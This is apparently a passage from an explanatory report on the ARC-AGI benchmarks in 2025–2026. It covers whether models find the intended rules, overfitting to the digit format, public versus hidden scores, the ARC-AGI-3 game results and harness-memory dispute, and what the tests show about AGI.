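For the invented puzzle in which a coloured cell becomes a full column, the practice puzzles might include versions where the line runs sideways, stops at an obstacle or changes colour halfway. A hidden task that combined two of these ideas would not be very new to the model, even though its developers had never seen it.

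The Foundation believes that something like this has happened with both grid benchmarks, but it doesn't know whether companies did it on purpose. Its wording became slightly firmer between December 2025 and the following spring, changing from "is happening" to "has happened", but its evidence was still the same line from Gemini.

Having read about ARC isn't enough to do well on it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the newest language models without reasoning still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1, even though its public puzzles had been online since 2019. This is compatible with the Foundation's theory, which is about practice in reasoning through puzzles, not recalling them.

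Knowing the format isn't enough for a high score. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grids and the same digits. Its score was 26% lower on the second test, while Opus 4.5's was 53% lower. So Anthropic improved something other than familiarity with the format between those two models, although practice on harder puzzles could be part of it.

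### Do models find the intended rule?

A correct grid doesn't show how a model arrived at it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models to write down their rule along with each answer. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly simple tasks in the ARC format, each about one idea such as "inside and outside". The researchers then judged by hand whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or was wrong. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, helped create ConceptARC and sits on the Foundation's academic panel.

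The models in this table read the grids as digits and could run Python code. The people saw pictures.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% |
| People | 73% | About 7% |

In one puzzle, the input is a strip of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. But the digits are arbitrary labels for the colours, so the rule could fail if the strip were recoloured, even though the answer would still be the middle colour.

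Shortcuts were most common in puzzles about overlapping shapes. In those puzzles, 71% of the models' rules that fitted the examples were unintended. In one case, Claude identified the bottom shape in a stack by finding the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding box.

The comparison with people is less certain than it looks in the table. For about 19% of the grids people got right, their rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers had relied on shortcuts, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That seems unlikely, but the true gap could well be smaller than 20 points. People might also use number tricks if they had to read digits instead of looking at pictures. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They object to treating a high score as proof of humanlike abstraction, whatever people would do with the same digits.

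These results also don't explain the later rise on ARC-AGI-2. The study used models from 2025, and o3 solved only about 3% of that benchmark. The team acknowledges that the ARC test sets may leave less room for shortcuts than ConceptARC does. When several rules interact, an accidental pattern is less likely to produce every cell of the correct output. A model can also take a shortcut on a puzzle completely new to it, so shortcuts don't necessarily indicate earlier practice.

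### What happens when the puzzles look different?

The same team also tested GPT-5.2 on the public evaluation tasks of both grid benchmarks. They replaced each digit with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark and 3 became an at sign, and changed nothing else. The model ran twice on each version at medium effort.

| Benchmark | Score with digits | Score with symbols | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
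| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% | 14 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% | 8 points |

Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, but they think it shows that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the digits by training on ARC tasks. The drop is probably real. It was about 55 of 400 tasks on ARC-AGI-1 but only about nine of 120 on ARC-AGI-2. The two symbol runs on ARC-AGI-2 differed by four tasks, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

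Practice on ARC is only one possible reason a model might do better when puzzles use numbers instead of symbols. Language models read far more tables of numbers than tables of punctuation, and a symbol such as the dollar sign has other meanings that could interfere. The form of the input can greatly affect results even when a model understands the puzzle. When o3 saw the ConceptARC tasks as images, with Python available, it produced the correct grid for only 29.2% of them but described the intended rule for 40.0%. It often misread the image, for example by getting the grid's size wrong.

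The symbol test also misses some kinds of familiarity. A model that had practised on a million grid puzzles could still recognise a mirrored pattern or a falling object drawn in punctuation marks. So although GPT-5.2 lost a third of its ARC-AGI-2 score on the test, practice could account for less or more than that.

Still, the test puts a rough limit on how much of the rise familiarity with the digits can explain. GPT-5.2 averaged 15% with symbols and one attempt per puzzle. The Foundation had measured o3 at 3% with digits and two attempts, although on the Semi-Private set. Most of the improvement from o3 to GPT-5.2 would remain even if the whole eight-point loss came from familiarity with ARC's notation.

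Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner experiment. The grids would still look like tables of numbers, but 0, for example, would no longer mean black, the usual background colour.

Researchers can also test models on new puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh generated puzzles automatically and kept 30 of them out of training. Versions of Qwen3.8-27B that they had fine-tuned for ARC solved 10–17% of those 30 (three to five puzzles) and 30–33% of the test inputs in the Public Evaluation set.

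The drop in scores on the new puzzles could mean the models were relying on familiarity with ARC's own puzzles, but the new puzzles also differed in other ways. A typical one was nearly twice as long, and the output had a different shape from the input in about 90% of the generated example pairs, compared with 30% in the public set. With test-time training, NVARC's smaller model showed no such drop, solving six of the 30 new puzzles and three of 18 public inputs. These samples are too small, and the puzzles too different, to show much about familiarity.

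### Public and hidden scores

A model that has memorised public tasks should do better on them than on the equally hard Semi-Private set. A few models have both scores. The public score for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from Imbue's run, and the figures for DeepSeek V4 Flash cover the first 30 public tasks in ARC Prize's list.

| Model | Public | Semi-Private | Public lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 77.1% | 11 |
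| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 95% | 90.4% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | 91% | 88.3% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (max) | 60% | 61.4% | −1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (high) | 60% | 56.0% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (low) | 37% | 46.0% | −9 |

Only Gemini's gap is hard to explain by chance. If the model were equally good at both sets, a difference of 11 points or more would occur about one time in 40. Training on the public tasks is a plausible explanation, but Imbue may have used different settings from the Foundation's, which could explain part of the gap.

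The gaps for Opus 5 are well within the range of chance. DeepSeek's are too, since a score on 30 tasks can easily be ten points too high or too low.

No model in the table did clearly better on the Semi-Private set than on the public one, as a model might if it had seen only the Semi-Private tasks. But a model that had seen both sets, or had practised on a million similar puzzles, wouldn't show a gap. The table is reasonable evidence about whether models memorised the public tasks, but weak evidence about other kinds of familiarity with the puzzles.

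### Is practice unfair?

People come to the test with practice too. Many have done jigsaws or played video games, and everyone has spent years looking at objects. A model that studies the public training tasks is using them as intended.

Some AI systems get far more practice with these puzzles than people do. NVARC trained its 2025 model on about 105,000 puzzles. A person who spent 2.7 minutes on each, the average for the Foundation's volunteers, would need around 590 eight-hour days to finish. Volunteers who said they were good at puzzles didn't clearly do better than the others, which suggests that ordinary puzzle experience helps people little on this test. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, a system that needs much more practice to reach the same score is less intelligent.

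Learning a format is also different from memorising answers. Each hidden task has its own rule, so even a well-practised model has to work out which ideas apply and how they fit together. ARC Prize acknowledges that reasoning models have shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", and says they can now overfit in this new way partly because they can handle puzzles further from their training data. A model that has practised the format has learned something real, but its score is less informative about how it handles unfamiliar problems.

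The open competition gives some idea of how far puzzle practice can go without a large language model. CompressARC, which doesn't practise on other puzzles, scored 4%, and the 76-million-parameter network that Faisal describes scored 35.69%. If that network trained only on grid puzzles, practice and good design were enough to solve about a third of the tasks.

### What do the private scores rule out?

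The best evidence that high scores don't depend on leaked answers is the 2026 competition, in which four teams passed 85% on the Private set. ARC Prize shares that set with only a few trusted parties. The teams' open models may have trained on almost anything on the internet, but not on these tasks, unless someone with access leaked them.

Frieder's score of 87.22% doesn't provide the same assurance because it comes from the Semi-Private set, which the Foundation had been sending to companies for more than a year by then.

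Offline systems with a small computing budget reached 85% on the Private tasks without a leak, so a leak isn't needed to explain scores above that level. This doesn't rule out that commercial models saw the Semi-Private tasks.

The scores don't show how much the winners owed to practice on similar puzzles. Entrants could train on the public tasks and on as many synthetic ones as they liked. The Private tasks have the same format and design as the public ones, so this practice should help about equally on both sets. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore recommends that designers who want to test true generalisation make their hidden tasks different in kind from any public examples.

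## Did a high score predict success on a different kind of new problem?

At first, a high score on ARC-AGI-2 did not predict success on ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar games. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2026 but 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. Later models had closed most of that gap by December, but it is still unclear how much of the early failure came from the models and how much from the testing software.

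### How the games work

Each ARC-AGI-3 game is a series of levels on a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. On each turn the player presses a key or selects a cell, and the game waits for the next move. There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, of which 55 are semi-private and 55 are private. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them.

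The score for each level compares the number of actions a model takes with the median for people who finished that level. The Foundation divides the human median by the model's count and squares the result, so a model that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level. It also stops a model that reaches five times the human median. Later levels count for more, so finishing only the first level of a five-level game at human pace earns 6.7% for that game. A model would score about 0.43% overall if it did this in three or four of the 55 semi-private games and finished no levels in the rest.

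The official human score is 100%, but as with ARC-AGI-2, this means that at least two testers solved each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The models of spring 2026 were also far behind the average tester, but by about half as much as the official figures suggest.

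### What went wrong in spring 2026?

The Foundation reviewed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person then checked the findings.

The most common error was to identify what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. By its sixth action, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the bucket and another poured paint, but it never combined the two actions into a plan.

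The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 guessed that ls20, a game about key combinations, might be Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. It then used its actions to test ideas that only made sense in Breakout.

Winning a level could reinforce a model's mistaken interpretation of a game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions by acting as if a click teleported its character, which worked because the level was simple. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

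Opus tended to settle on a false theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 considered more theories, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 correctly described the mirrored movement but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

Both habits do less harm in a grid puzzle, where the solver has all the examples from the start and can check any number of theories against them without penalty. In a game, the player has to choose actions that will reveal the rules, and each test of a wrong theory lowers the score.

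The analysis is less certain for GPT-5.5 than for Opus because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test. The Foundation instead studied separate runs in which it prompted the model for fuller explanations.

### How fast did the gap close?

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The Foundation attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger reasoning. ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in September. Faisal reports December scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

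All the ARC-AGI-3 scores below come from the Foundation's Standard harness, the basic software that it uses for every company's models.

| Model | Released (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | About 69% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 77.1% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 85.0% | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
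| GPT-6 Astra | September | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 95.8% | 70.3% |

There doesn't seem to be a published correlation between the two benchmarks. For these eight models the rank correlation is 0.83, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both tests. Newer models do better on nearly every test, so two benchmarks that measured quite different skills could still produce a correlation this high.

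Among models released within a few months of each other, the ARC-AGI-2 score was a poor predictor of performance on the games. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.6 by about 16 points on the grid puzzles but did slightly worse on the games. GPT-5.6 led Opus 5 on the puzzles, and GPT-6.2 led Fable 5.2, but both GPT models were well behind on the games. However, those two leads were only two and a half puzzles each, and the Standard harness may have lowered the scores of OpenAI's models.

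### The dispute over memory

The Standard harness gives a model no tools and only a very short instruction to win and to reply with an action. The model's visible reply carries over to the next turn, so it can leave itself notes. But reasoning models do most of their thinking in private, and OpenAI found in July that the harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 could therefore see its recent moves and brief notes, but had to work out the game again on each turn.

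OpenAI turned on two features that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of deleting the oldest part. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

News coverage compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but this is unfair to Opus, whose score appears to come from the harder semi-private games. GPT-5.6 had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the same harness.

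In a reply quoted by The Decoder, Chollet ruled out software that is built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, but acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings.

The Foundation then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. What it calls the Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

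| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference to how well Astra did. Without it, Astra generally did better the longer it reasoned, probably because it had to work out the game again from its notes on every turn. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every setting, so remembering earlier work saved more computing than it used.

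ARC Prize now reports results from both the Standard harness and the adapter. It argues that the Standard harness contains everything needed to solve a game and treats all companies alike, and that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The adapter result serves a more practical purpose by measuring how well a model plays with the memory features its maker designed for it.

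Both numbers are useful because neither condition is completely fair. Human testers remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so a harness that deletes a model's thoughts puts the model at a disadvantage they didn't have. But adapters differ between companies, and a score obtained with an adapter reflects that software as well as the model.

The choice of harness also affects which model looks best. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with its own adapter but only 49.8% on the Standard harness, where both models scored below Fable 5.2.

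### Did poor memory cause the low spring scores?

It probably caused some of the failure, especially for OpenAI's and Google's models. Their replies had no visible reasoning until the Foundation changed its prompt in June, so the models carried almost nothing forward. Part of the rise from GPT-5.5's 0.43% to GPT-5.6's 7.8% may therefore come from the new prompt.

This problem didn't affect Anthropic's models, which also scored below 1%. With memory features, GPT-5.6 reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private ones with much the same features. Most of that difference must come from Astra being a better model. Nobody seems to have published a score for GPT-5.5 with these features, so the size of the effect on the spring results is unknown.

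A team at Duke University built a harness that does much more than give the model a memory. The model writes Python code to search its record of earlier moves. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

By the Foundation's own account, the researchers had targeted three other games and hadn't seen the rest of the public set, so their harness did carry over to a new game, TR87. This counts against the Foundation's conclusion that software designed around known games doesn't carry over to new ones. The result also suggests that Opus 4.6 could read the grids well enough and reason its way through at least some games once the harness organised its work.

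In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe software that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and plan its moves inside the program. This guards against the errors the Foundation had found, because a false theory about teleporting would soon lead to a wrong prediction. The team reported 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are self-reported, and the public games are the easier ones. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raised the average.

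The offline competition produced similar evidence on hidden games. Frieder used the same open model for both ARC benchmarks and scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. The agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which they could consult after the earlier conversation was no longer available. The team didn't train the model on the test games.

Reading the grid may have been another obstacle. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that use short strings of characters to imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the real benchmark, cleared every level of all five. But the imitations left out some of the spatial logic, and clearing a level is easier than clearing it in as few moves as a person. The Duke result, in which Opus 4.6 played TR87 well from the same kind of grid, is also evidence against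 reading the grid being the main obstacle.

This evidence suggests that the spring models could do more of the necessary reasoning than their scores showed, but needed outside software to make them record and test their theories. The ability to manage that process without help is part of what the Foundation wanted to measure.

### What had ARC-AGI-2 measured?

One interpretation is that models had learned a narrow skill at grid puzzles. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* predicted that the spring results would encourage critics who see language models as sophisticated pattern matchers, and a model that mistakes an unfamiliar game for Breakout fits that description. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* argues that systems can do well on static puzzles without being able to learn on their own.

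The survey's evidence for this is weak. It cites a 2025 trial of ARC-AGI-3 in which the best entry, a neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen, scored 12.58%. That network wasn't known for solving static puzzles. GPT-5.5's results are much better evidence because the same model was tested on both benchmarks.

The rise to 81.2% in about eight months weakens the argument that language models in general can't handle unfamiliar games, but it doesn't show that skill at grid puzzles helped them. Companies may have trained later models on similar games, as they may have done with the puzzles, although the hidden games' different mechanics should limit how much that training helps.

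The Foundation interprets the earlier tests as measuring a real but incomplete ability. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* calls this ability "passive fluid intelligence", meaning that the solver receives all the evidence and only has to find the rule. The games also require the solver to explore, choose a goal and plan.

GPT-5.6's other results support this view. According to OpenAI, the model that scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the low score "scandalous" for a model so good at mathematics and coding. An unsolved conjecture is a new problem, but mathematicians have already stated exactly what must be proved. A model can therefore be very good at solving new problems with a clear goal but poor at working out what the goal is.

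This fits the evidence better than the narrow-skill view does. Memory handling exaggerated the early gap, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 remained so far below Astra when both could keep their reasoning. In spring 2026, a high ARC-AGI-2 score was good evidence that a model could reason from given examples, but very poor evidence of how it would explore an unfamiliar setting.

### What does a solved test show about AGI?

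The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It treats each benchmark as a measure of the remaining gap, and makes a new benchmark when AI closes that gap. A low score can therefore show that a system falls short of AGI, but a high score can't show that a system has reached AGI.

In the spring, *ARC-AGI-3* said the two grid benchmarks had detected the arrival of AI reasoning between late 2024 and late 2025, and linked that reasoning to the success of coding agents. It also argued that people, unlike models, can reason about subjects they don't already know well.

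With its adapter, at max effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The Foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than a person, even in games it solved. Astra's best run was still expensive, at about $342 per game, while the Foundation had paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they finished.

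After this result, ARC Prize said that Astra represented "meaningful progress towards generalization" but that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't think they capture the complexity of the real world. It had already said at the launch that solving ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI.

OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which neither ARC benchmark tests. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes article, OpenAI highlighted the 99.9% score in its announcement but gave no Astra result for GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks.

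The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can both apply known ideas and come up with new ones.
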